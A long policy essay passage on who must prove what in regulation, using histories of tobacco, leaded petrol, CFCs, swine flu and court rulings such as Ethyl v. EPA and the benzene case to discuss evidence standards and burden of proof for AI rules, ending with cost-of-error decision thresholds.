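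Not all the doubters worked for the industry. The centre's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking* notes that in 1959 John Talbott, the editor of the American Medical Association's journal, disputed Burney's claim that the evidence was sufficient. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* distinguishes vested interests that fear short-term costs from scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that one thing causes another. The agency criticises both, but more data will eventually persuade a demanding scientist.

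In January 1964 a Surgeon General's report called smoking a hazard that warranted "appropriate remedial action". The University of Delaware Library's *Cigarette Labeling* recounts that in June the Federal Trade Commission ordered warnings on packs from January 1965 and in advertisements from July. At a hearing earlier in 1964, the cigarette companies' defenders argued from economic necessity and free enterprise, as Time reported, and did not dispute the danger.

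By March 1965, cigarette makers were arguing about the evidence again. The Cry Wolf Project quotes Bowman Gray, chairman of R. J. Reynolds, telling a Senate committee that any warning should reflect "the lack of definitive clinical and laboratory scientific evidence". The cancer doctor who asked Congress for "reasonably positive" evidence had set a sensible standard, and the studies of smokers had already met it. Gray wanted evidence that researchers could hardly supply, since no ethics board would let them assign people to smoke for thirty years.

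Congress required a warning on packs that year but barred the commission from requiring any in advertisements. The industry had reportedly accepted a weak label in return for that protection, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. Cigarette commercials stayed on American television until 1971.

S. J. Green, as head of research at British American Tobacco, helped to run the company's campaign of denial and later broke with it. Casper and colleagues quote Green as saying, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" goes too far, because some demands for proof have been right, as the false alarms below show.

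### Fossil fuels and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues say that the fossil fuel industry used the same methods. They draw on the historians Oreskes and Conway, who found that companies also spread doubt about acid rain and the ozone layer. Their own climate example is a 1990 passage in which Singer wrote that the science included "lots of uncertainty" and needed more observation, and opposed "drastic" action "at this time". This is weaker evidence, because an honest scientist could have written the same thing in 1990. Repeating it becomes harder to defend as the observations come in. The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases, took effect in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

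Governments moved faster on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning to 1974, when chemists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning, while researchers were still arguing about what had caused the hole. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, and governments tightened it as the evidence grew.

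The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The figures depend on a model of a world without the treaty, but the benefit was probably very large.

The ozone case shows that governments can act before they have full proof, but those governments had a specific chemical theory, measurements of the damage and a short list of companies that made the gases. AI regulators also have a short list of companies, but they have much less theory and far fewer measurements to work from, at least for the worst outcomes.

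### When precaution was the mistake

In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new strain of flu that resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Ford asked the country's leading flu experts what to do, and they voted unanimously to vaccinate everyone. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution", Ford said later. The government vaccinated 40 million people before officials stopped the programme in December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The flu never came back. The programme cost the federal government more than $100 million, and over 4,100 lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

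One member of the vaccine committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This was a sound request for evidence because the member said what to wait for, and the vaccine would be ready if that sign appeared. The committee barely discussed the idea. Its drawback was that vaccination could come too late. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began.

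Hansen and Tickner tell this story in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They gathered 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. A case counted only if the authorities had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist. The reviewers sorted the cases like this:

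- In about a third, the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, did harm mountain spruce forests in the eastern United States.
- In another third the science was unsettled, as with the long-term effects of mobile phones.
- Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, trade-offs between two risks, or cases in which the critics had looked at only one risk among several. The reviewers put the scare about the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism among the unregulated alarms, and nuclear power among the cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly.
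- Four were genuine false alarms: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long refusal to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a crop disease that did little damage the second time.

Hansen and Tickner's review found four false alarms among 88 cases, but it took those cases from the writings of critics of regulation. Four in 88 is therefore not the error rate of precautionary rules, which is unknown. The review does not support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that false alarms are "few and far between" and that the fear of them is misplaced.

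In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's (2007) *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox found that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks as "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. That could explain why they found so few false alarms.

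The definition is also lopsided. The reviewers wanted strong evidence of safety before they would call a rule mistaken, much as Kehoe wanted proof of harm before anyone could call leaded petrol dangerous. Such evidence is rare, and the reviewers themselves noted that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" class. A fair tally would count the unsettled third for neither side.

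Another objection is that a rule can be a costly mistake even when the risk is real. The reviewers left nuclear power out of their count of unreal risks partly because accidents and waste are real dangers. They also pointed out that American orders for new plants had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mainly for economic reasons. That is a fair reply to people who blame precaution for the whole decline. But critics had complained that the country burned more fossil fuel instead, and the count cannot show whether they were right. The free-market Institut Molinari (2013) objected that such a count leaves out the largest costs, including lost innovation and the lost benefits of banned products.

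Food irradiation shows the harm a precautionary restriction can do. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies found fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. The World Health Organization found the process safe in 1981, and US government economists later estimated that its benefits would exceed its costs by more than two to one. The 1968 decision was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but it kept a useful product from people for many years.

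### The charge against AI companies

Casper and colleagues fear that AI companies could repeat the tobacco industry's pattern. They argue that an industry facing regulation gains from funding research, stressing disagreements and asking for consensus before anyone acts. AI companies also employ or fund a large share of AI researchers, which may bias what gets studied. Casper and colleagues use the seventeen researchers' 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy as their main example of a conflict of interest. The article did not disclose five business ties, and they argue that a policymaker who knew of those ties might have read it very differently.

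They are right about disclosure, but they offer no evidence that the business ties changed what the article recommended. They also warn readers against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one bloc. Lofgren, for example, whose letter supplies one of their three anonymous passages, is a legislator who wanted action on other AI harms.

The tobacco comparison also can't show that AI is dangerous. A company has reason to ask for more evidence even when its product is harmless, so we can learn almost nothing about the product from the request. Studies of smokers showed that cigarettes cause cancer, and the industry's behaviour only explains why governments took so long to act on those studies. Kehoe called the hazards of leaded petrol "hypothetical in character", a phrase that the Oxford Lead Symposium lists among common forms of denial. The swine flu pandemic predicted in 1976 was hypothetical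 too, and the people who doubted it were right. People remember the cases in which doubters were wrong, partly because those cases left victims.

The comparison with leaded petrol supports a narrower conclusion, that an industry should not control the research into its own product's safety. Lead research went wrong because one industry controlled it, and that arrangement would have been bad even if leaded petrol had turned out to be safe.

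Cigarette companies spent decades denying the danger of smoking, whereas the heads of three leading AI developers asked in September 2026 to slow down, which does not fit the tobacco strategy.

### What companies tell federal agencies

US agencies that propose a rule must generally publish it, invite written comments and consider them. Researchers can read these comments to see what evidence companies give regulators. Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by submitting large amounts of technical material.

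*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* tests for this in AI policy. The researchers, at the University of Washington, found 40 dockets on AI (files on proposed rules or requests for information) that led to a government response, from 10 federal agencies. Of the 13,698 comments in these dockets, they kept 2,664 after removing, among others, comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. They used an AI model to pick out the citations, and it found 81% to 90% of those that people had marked by hand in a test set. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length. The figures below are multiples of the rate for businesses.

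| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals, and they mostly cited websites. Under information capture, they should have supplied the most technical sources. They also did not stand out for citing their own work. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of all such citations, and those commenters included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 39% for universities.

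This is why the researchers found little support for capture through comments alone. That finding does not cover companies' lobbying, testimony to Congress or statements to the press. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence is submitted in the associations' names. Counting citations also misses technical claims that companies make without a source, and the researchers left out reports attached to comments. They could not measure whether any comment changed a rule. Even a match between the rules and what businesses wanted would not have proved capture, since a regulator may agree with a company because the company is right.

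The researchers add that the low citation rate conflicts with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. The point is fair but limited, because they did not record what position each comment took and so can't say whether the companies that call for evidence are the ones that supply little of it.

### Four questions to ask

These histories suggest four questions to ask when someone says the evidence is not good enough. The questions test whether the request for better evidence is sound, not whether the existing evidence is sufficient.

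1. Does the objector say what evidence would be enough? Kehoe promised to act on "an actual hazard" but left open what would count as one, and Nriagu compares holding the industry to his promise to shooting at a moving target. Supporters of regulation can fail here too. Henderson wanted "absolute proof" that leaded petrol was safe before it went on general sale, and no study could have supplied that.
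2. Does the objector support gathering the evidence, and letting outsiders do it? The second half is essential, because cigarette companies paid for research for decades. A deadline helps as well.
3. Does the objector disclose any interest in the outcome? In 1925 an Ohio health official, Emery Hayhurst, wrote an unsigned editorial in a public health journal that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. Few readers knew that Ethyl was paying him as a consultant.
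4. Does the objector apply the same standard to claims of benefit? Midgley drove a car on a blend of petrol and alcohol in 1921 and praised it to fellow engineers. By 1925, with money invested in lead, he and his employer denied that any alternative existed. Lofgren and her colleagues made a milder version of this mistake when they dismissed SB 1047's "hypothetical risks" and then warned that the bill could have unintended consequences for American competitiveness. Those were hypothetical too.

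The fourth question applies to supporters of regulation as well as opponents. Kaivanto (2025) compares moderate versions of the precautionary principle with the "innovation principle" that its opponents prefer, and argues that they are compatible because both require a regulator to consider the harm from wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm from wrongly allowing it. A supporter of AI rules who demands rigorous proof of safety but accepts a guess about compliance costs also applies a double standard.

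The seventeen researchers' article is a good test case for these questions because its critics have examined it closely. It does only moderately well on the first question. The researchers did not say how high their "high evidentiary standard" should be. The blueprint they proposed could have set that level, but they left it for others to write.

They do better on the second. They called for a registry, evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and asked policymakers to invest in risk research and look into transparency requirements. A group that only wanted delay would have little reason to propose so many ways of finding problems. But they gave regulators no particular role in most of this, and the history of lead shows what can happen when companies are left to collect the evidence.

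On disclosure the article fails. The note that the researchers added later tells a reader to be suspicious without saying of whom.

On the last question, the proposed research programme is one-sided. Its milestones include research on marginal risk but no similar study of the benefits that a strict rule would sacrifice. A legislator would need both kinds of research to judge a ban.

Together, the answers make the article look more like a sincere request for evidence with a serious lapse in disclosure than like the tobacco strategy. A legislator who received the article could ask the researchers who pays each of them and what finding would lead them to support a binding limit on AI developers.

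## Deciding who must prove what

In 1925, Kehoe wanted proof of harm before leaded petrol was restricted, while Henderson wanted proof of safety before it was allowed. Nobody could prove either at the time, so the decision depended on whose rule was used.

Supporters of precaution often describe their aim as shifting the burden of proof, as Henderson wanted, but only some versions of the precautionary principle would do that. The version that governments have endorsed most widely does not. The best-known court rulings in favour of cautious regulators lowered the standard of proof without shifting the burden.

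### Two wordings of the precautionary principle

Governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under its Principle 15, they may not cite scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

A stronger wording came out of a private meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science & Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives their statement in full. They wrote that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They added that "the proponent of an activity, rather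 than the public", should carry the burden of proof.

The organisers thought that existing methods, such as cost-benefit analysis, gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. A document from California's environmental protection agency, CalEPA (2016), likewise says that dangerous products are treated as "innocent until proven guilty". This was a fair description of most industrial chemicals, but not of medicines, whose makers already had to prove them safe before selling them.

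Philosophers commonly divide precautionary principles into four parts: the harm that triggers the principle, the evidence it requires, the action it calls for, and how strongly it calls for that action.

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links may be unproven |
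| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost |
| Force | Uncertainty is no excuse for delay | Measures should be taken, and the proponent bears the burden of proof |

Suppose a single laboratory study suggests that a pesticide disorients bees, and nobody has yet tested this in the field. A ban would cost farmers $200 million a year, while a rule against spraying when crops are in flower would cost $5 million.

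If the bees would recover within a season, the damage is not irreversible and arguably not serious, so Principle 15 may not apply. The Wingspread wording would still apply, because it covers any threat of harm. A minister limited to cost-effective measures could easily defend the flowering rule but would have difficulty defending the ban. The ban would be much easier to defend without that limit.

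The two wordings differ most in strength. Principle 15 is one of the mild versions, so the minister can still choose not to act, for example because farmers have no good substitute for the pesticide. Under the Wingspread wording, the minister should act, and the manufacturer would have to pay for the field study and might have to keep the pesticide off the market until the results came in. Writers on the subject call a principle like Rio's weak precaution because it permits action under uncertainty without requiring it. Strong precaution requires action or puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

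Neither wording sets a minimum amount of evidence. Both list gaps in the evidence that do not matter, but one study of confused bees might still be plenty or far too little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists how plausible a threat must be as one of the open questions. The Wingspread statement also moves the burden of proof without setting the standard of proof. Its organisers wrote that those responsible for a product must "vouch for its harmlessness". Nobody could do that for any product if the requirement were taken literally, which is the basis for critics' claim that strong precaution forbids everything.

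### What courts have required of regulators

Judges have had to set the missing minimum standard of proof. The leading US case is about leaded petrol. Congress had authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA told refiners to cut lead in stages, over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm, or at least proof that harm was probable.

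They won at first. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011), most of a three-judge panel held that the EPA had applied the wrong standard, and that its evidence was too weak even for the standard it had chosen. The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

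Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that to endanger people is to threaten them, and that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes unharmed. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify a rule just as a greater risk of a lesser harm can. The court therefore rejected the companies' fallback argument that harm must be "probable", because a fixed requirement of that kind would leave out how bad the harm would be.

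Wright also explained why the EPA could not have obtained much better evidence. The feared effects would take a lifetime to appear, but cars had emitted lead at the then-current rate for at most 15 to 20 years. Everyone breathed in lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People also took in lead from food and old paint, and it would have been unethical to dose volunteers with it. The EPA could therefore rely on trends, preliminary results and projections from imperfect data, if it explained its reasoning and did not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

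Anyone studying a possible AI catastrophe faces similar obstacles, so the ruling appeals to supporters of AI rules. But the EPA started with many more agreed facts. The companies essentially accepted that lead is toxic in high concentrations, that the body can absorb it from the air, and that petrol produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Their dispute was about the dose, whereas experts in AI still disagree about whether some of the feared mechanisms would work at all.

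Ethyl had also argued that lead from petrol could be regulated only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright disagreed. In his example, 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood might be harmless if it came from the air, and so might another 30 from food, but the 60 together would threaten health. A small marginal risk from AI could likewise matter when added to other risks.

Wright also compared the fuel rule with another part of the same law, under which the EPA had to show an actual "adverse effect" before listing a pollutant. Congress had demanded firmer evidence for listing, which was more disruptive than the fuel rule because it required every state to meet national limits on a fixed timetable, whatever the cost.

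In 1980 the Supreme Court limited how far an agency could regulate on weak evidence of harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia at high exposures, but the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million was, in Justice John Paul Stevens's words, "sketchy at best". OSHA did not think it needed such evidence, because its policy was to presume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless somebody clearly proved otherwise, and then to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The Wingspread statement called for the same burden of proof twenty years later.

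The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit. Stevens's opinion, which never had more than four of the nine votes, put the burden back on OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk. This standard involves two probabilities, the chance that a significant risk exists and the chance that it harms a given worker. A regulator who is 60% sure that a chemical will kill one worker in a thousand has met the standard, even though any particular worker will almost certainly not die from it.

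Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left the agency to set the threshold somewhere between them. Both examples concern the risk to one person. The opinion gives no figure for a different kind of risk, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single event that kills a million people.

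OSHA lost because it had not tried to estimate the risk, even though an estimate was available. Industry witnesses had calculated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to about one worker in 2,000, not far from Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. OSHA rejected the calculation. Accepting it might have helped OSHA's case, though Stevens declined to say what the evidence could have supported.

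Stevens also suggested a way to regulate with weaker evidence. OSHA could set the limit at a level its evidence supported and require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than that. The tests would then show if the limit was too lax.

The European case concerned antibiotics in animal feed. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, banned four of them as growth promoters, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make the drugs hospitals relied on less effective. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm, and said the Danish data did not justify a ban. When Denmark then sent a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer, the committee replied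 that the study added nothing new.

Pfizer sued and asked for the ban to be suspended until the case was decided. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a judge refused in 1999, because nobody could rule out a rise in resistance and the consequences would be very serious. The ban therefore stayed in force during the case, at Pfizer's expense, while the risk was still uncertain.

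Pfizer also lost the case. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, sets out the reasoning in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*. The Court of First Instance held that the authorities could act without conclusive evidence and without waiting for people to fall ill. But they could not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture that nobody had checked scientifically. They first had to have independent experts assess the risk as thoroughly as the data allowed. They could then overrule the experts if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. Once scientists had assessed the risk, it was for politicians to decide how much risk society should accept.

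Segnana approves of this division of labour, and it is sensible in principle. But the court relaxed the safeguard in the same case that established it. The Council had never obtained a proper expert opinion on the rat study, and the court excused this as an exceptional circumstance.

In each of these cases, the regulators had to justify their rules, and they won when they could show a risk with some scientific support. No court required a company to prove that its product was safe. Stevens noted that in laws on toxic substances, Congress had sometimes moved the burden onto a rule's opponents. If supporters of AI rules want developers to bear the burden of proof, they will probably have to persuade a legislature to require it.

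European law has not settled who must prove what for AI either. Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, observes that EU courts treat precaution as a general principle of law but apply it unevenly. Uncertainty can be a reason to act in environmental policy, but Amodio argues that officials working on AI policy mostly treat it as a temporary gap that better data will fill. The contrast is a little overdrawn, because the EU's AI Act makes some developers check their systems against set requirements before selling them.

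### The 2025 order on federal science

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that gives American agencies further instructions on how to produce and use research. It lists nine marks of good science, including that research should be reproducible, open about error, free of conflicts of interest, and designed so that false hypotheses can be disproved. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings where they can, document their uncertainties, and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

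Under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent" to the decision. This instruction matters most for rare disasters. The order gives the example of a fisheries agency that based a decision about right whales on a worst-case projection it considered "very likely" wrong. A federal court later overturned that decision.

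Under the order, each statute still determines who bears the burden of proof. The order also does not apply to the non-scientific side of a decision, such as how much risk is acceptable. In practice, it could still raise the standard of proof. The case for guarding against a rare catastrophe depends on an unlikely but extremely bad scenario, which a cautious official might leave out. But "pertinent" is vague enough that another official could apply it to the same scenario, since Wright's reasoning makes severity part of the danger.

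The order requires agencies to be open about how likely all their assumptions are, but it restricts only overly cautious ones, even though overly optimistic assumptions are equally bad science. On national security, agency heads alone decide how far the order applies, so an assessment of AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks might be entirely exempt.

A supporter quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* (2025) called the order "a sea-change in national policy". FABBS's *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, backed the order's stated goals but pointed out that the administration was also proposing drastic cuts to the federal science agencies. This criticism is serious because a government that asks for better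 evidence while cutting the money for collecting it will mostly get fewer rules.

### Four ways to allocate the burden

A legislature can divide up the work of proof in at least four ways.

| Rule | Who must prove what | Who loses if nobody can prove anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before sale | The developer must show that the product is safe enough | The developer, and people the product would have helped |
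| Duty of care | Whoever sues must show that the developer was careless | The public, which bears the risk |
| Duty to disclose | The developer must report what it knows, but nobody has to prove danger or safety | The public, though it knows more about the risk |
| Liability after harm | Victims must show that the product caused their injuries | The victims |

Medicines are the usual example of approval before sale, but requiring approval does not end arguments about the standard of proof. The EU also requires approval for pesticides, and *Fact or Fiction* describes how the EU's highest court has still had to consider whether the procedure is precautionary enough.

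A duty of care requires proof about the developer's conduct rather than about the product. This makes the duty easier to enforce when the danger is uncertain, because a court can often tell whether a company skipped an obvious test even if nobody knows what the test would have found.

Legislatures can combine these rules, and usually do. The Rio Declaration combines Principle 15 with a call for environmental assessments before governments approve activities likely to do significant damage (Principle 17) and a call for states to develop laws on liability and compensation (Principle 13). Legislatures can also shift the burden of proof within a rule, for instance by presuming that a product caused an injury unless its maker shows otherwise.

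Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be. A company that can't sell without proof will pay for research, but one that faces only lawsuits may prefer not to study the risks too closely, since a worrying result could help the people who sue it.

### One model release under each rule

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new AI model as an online service, and some experts fear that it could help amateurs make a dangerous virus. The developer runs a trial in which 40 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless task that resembles one step in making the virus. Five of the 20 volunteers who have the model succeed, compared with three of the 20 who have only the internet.

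The critics point out that the success rate was 25% with the model and 15% without it. The developer correctly replies that chance could easily produce such a gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-percentage-point decrease in the success rate to a 35-point increase, so the trial doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous or safe.

Under a rule requiring approval before sale, the regulator refuses permission. The developer would need nearly 500 volunteers in each group to measure the gap to within five percentage points. It has a strong reason to pay for them, because it earns nothing from the model until the results are in. Meanwhile, doctors and programmers can't use the model for harmless work, and if the larger trial finds no effect, that delay will have been unnecessary.

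Under a duty of care, the model goes on sale. If the state sues, it does not need to prove that the model is dangerous. It has to convince a judge that a careful developer would have run a larger trial, or blocked questions about viruses. The state has a good chance if other developers routinely do these things. If the industry has no settled practice, the judge has little to compare the developer with, and the state will probably lose. (SB 1047 relied largely on a duty of this kind.)

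Under a duty to disclose, the developer publishes the trial and releases the model. Outsiders can see at once that 20 people per group is too few. A university might repeat the experiment with 500, and a legislator might use the result to argue for a stricter rule. But nobody can stop the sale during the months this takes, and if the model is dangerous, an attacker can use it in that time.

Under liability alone, the developer can sell the model and keep the trial private. Victims can sue only after an attack, and they then have to show that the model made a real difference to an attacker who probably also used textbooks and other software. Even if they succeed, the developer may be unable to pay. A company worth $50 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can cover at most 5% of it. A developer that knows this has less reason to be careful than the size of the harm warrants. Compulsory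 insurance would help, but only if an insurer were willing to price the risk based on a trial of 40 people.

So with the same 40 results, the model stays off the market under approval but is allowed under the other three rules. Approval also gives the developer the strongest reason to find out more. But it delays every harmless model too, and how much that matters depends on how much is lost by waiting and how bad the attack would be.

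### Can anyone prove a technology safe?

Opponents of requiring approval before sale object that nobody can prove a product will never hurt anyone, because there is always another use or another user to test. They argue that no developer could meet a requirement to prove safety, so the rule amounts to a ban.

OSHA's policy required industry to demonstrate a completely safe level of benzene, even though OSHA believed that nobody could.

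The reply is that developers can be asked to prove only that their safeguards are adequate. Drug regulators approve medicines with known and sometimes fatal side effects when they judge that the benefits to patients outweigh the harm. In *Ethyl*, the court relaxed the burden on the regulator in a similar way, letting the EPA show a significant risk because it could not prove actual harm. It is only fair to relax the burden on developers too, by not requiring them to prove that disaster is impossible.

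In the virus example, the developer could make claims specific enough for a test to disprove. It could try to show that the model refuses the dangerous questions, and that hired experts could not get round the refusals in 200 hours. It could also try to show that the model would be hard to steal, and that the developer can shut the service down quickly if something goes wrong.

This answers the objection in principle, but several difficulties remain. The required safeguards may not cover the danger that turns out to matter. A model that withstands 200 hours of attack may fail after 2,000. Lofgren's complaint that nobody had validated the tests applies even more strongly here than it did to SB 1047, because under an approval rule a developer with no accepted test to pass cannot sell at all. Somebody also has to decide what counts as adequate, and a regulator who keeps raising the standard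 will end up asking for proof of safety again.

Open models are the hardest case because people who download a model can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A rule requiring working safeguards and a way to withdraw the model would therefore keep many open models off the market, including harmless ones, unless their developers could show that the models were too weak to be dangerous without these protections.

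## Setting the threshold from the costs of being wrong

Once a legislature has decided who must prove what, it still has to decide how strong the proof must be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that even a scientist can't settle this from the evidence alone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

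Rudner compared two factory checks, one for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient in a drug and one for defects in a batch of belt buckles. We would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

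Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A common objection to scientists weighing the costs of such errors is that they should report a probability and leave politicians to decide whether it is high enough. Rudner replied that settling on a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a scientist can give a range and say how uncertain it is. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a better reply, which is that scientists make choices about error long before they have a probability to report.

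Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The table gives the number of rats in which they found liver tumours.

| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
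| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The 1990 panel used a newer classification of liver abnormalities, meant to make the readings clearer. Its seven members still disagreed and settled doubtful slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after the panel's reading.

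Pathologists will miss some dangers if they class every doubtful growth as harmless, and will raise false alarms if they class them all as cancer. Hiding the doses from them would not have solved this, because heavily dosed rats had other liver damage that revealed the dose. A larger study reduces both kinds of error, but Douglas puts the cost of a two-year study of 200 rats at about $3 million.

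People who test AI models face the same choice when they have to decide whether a model's half-correct instructions count as help. Steele concludes in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid such judgements. They can at least say how they counted the borderline cases, so that a legislator who fears the other mistake more can count them differently.

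### Two costs and one threshold

The same reasoning can give a legislator a number. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, with each cost measured against what the right decision would have brought. A legislator who regulates is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. For a legislator who does not regulate, it is p × M. Regulating is the better choice when

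p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, which is the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed danger, as many people think convicting an innocent person is compared with acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 91%.

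Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to put either of them in dollars. The formula can also be used to infer the ratio from someone's threshold. Someone who would refuse to regulate whenever the chance of disaster is below 50% is treating an unnecessary rule as at least as bad as failing to prevent the disaster.

### Rules that remove part of the risk

Few rules would prevent a disaster outright, and a rule should get credit only for the part of the risk it removes. Let p now be the chance that the disaster would happen in a given year without the rule. Let L be the loss if it does, r the share of the risk that the rule removes, and C the rule's yearly cost. The rule then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a year, which is worth more than its cost if

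p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year and removes 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. Then r × L is $200 billion, and the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5% a year, which is about 5% over ten years. Someone who thinks such a disaster has a 10% chance within a decade should therefore support the rule, and someone who thinks the chance is 2% should oppose it.

The two formulas give the same threshold. If no disaster is coming, the rule wastes $1 billion, so F is $1 billion. If one is coming, going without the rule loses $200 billion of expected protection but saves the rule's $1 billion cost, so M is $199 billion. F / (F + M) is again 1/200.

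The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Threshold per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.5% |
| The rule costs $10 billion | 5% |
| The disaster would cost $10 trillion | 0.05% |
| The rule removes 2% of the risk | 5% |
| The rule removes 80% of the risk | 0.125% |

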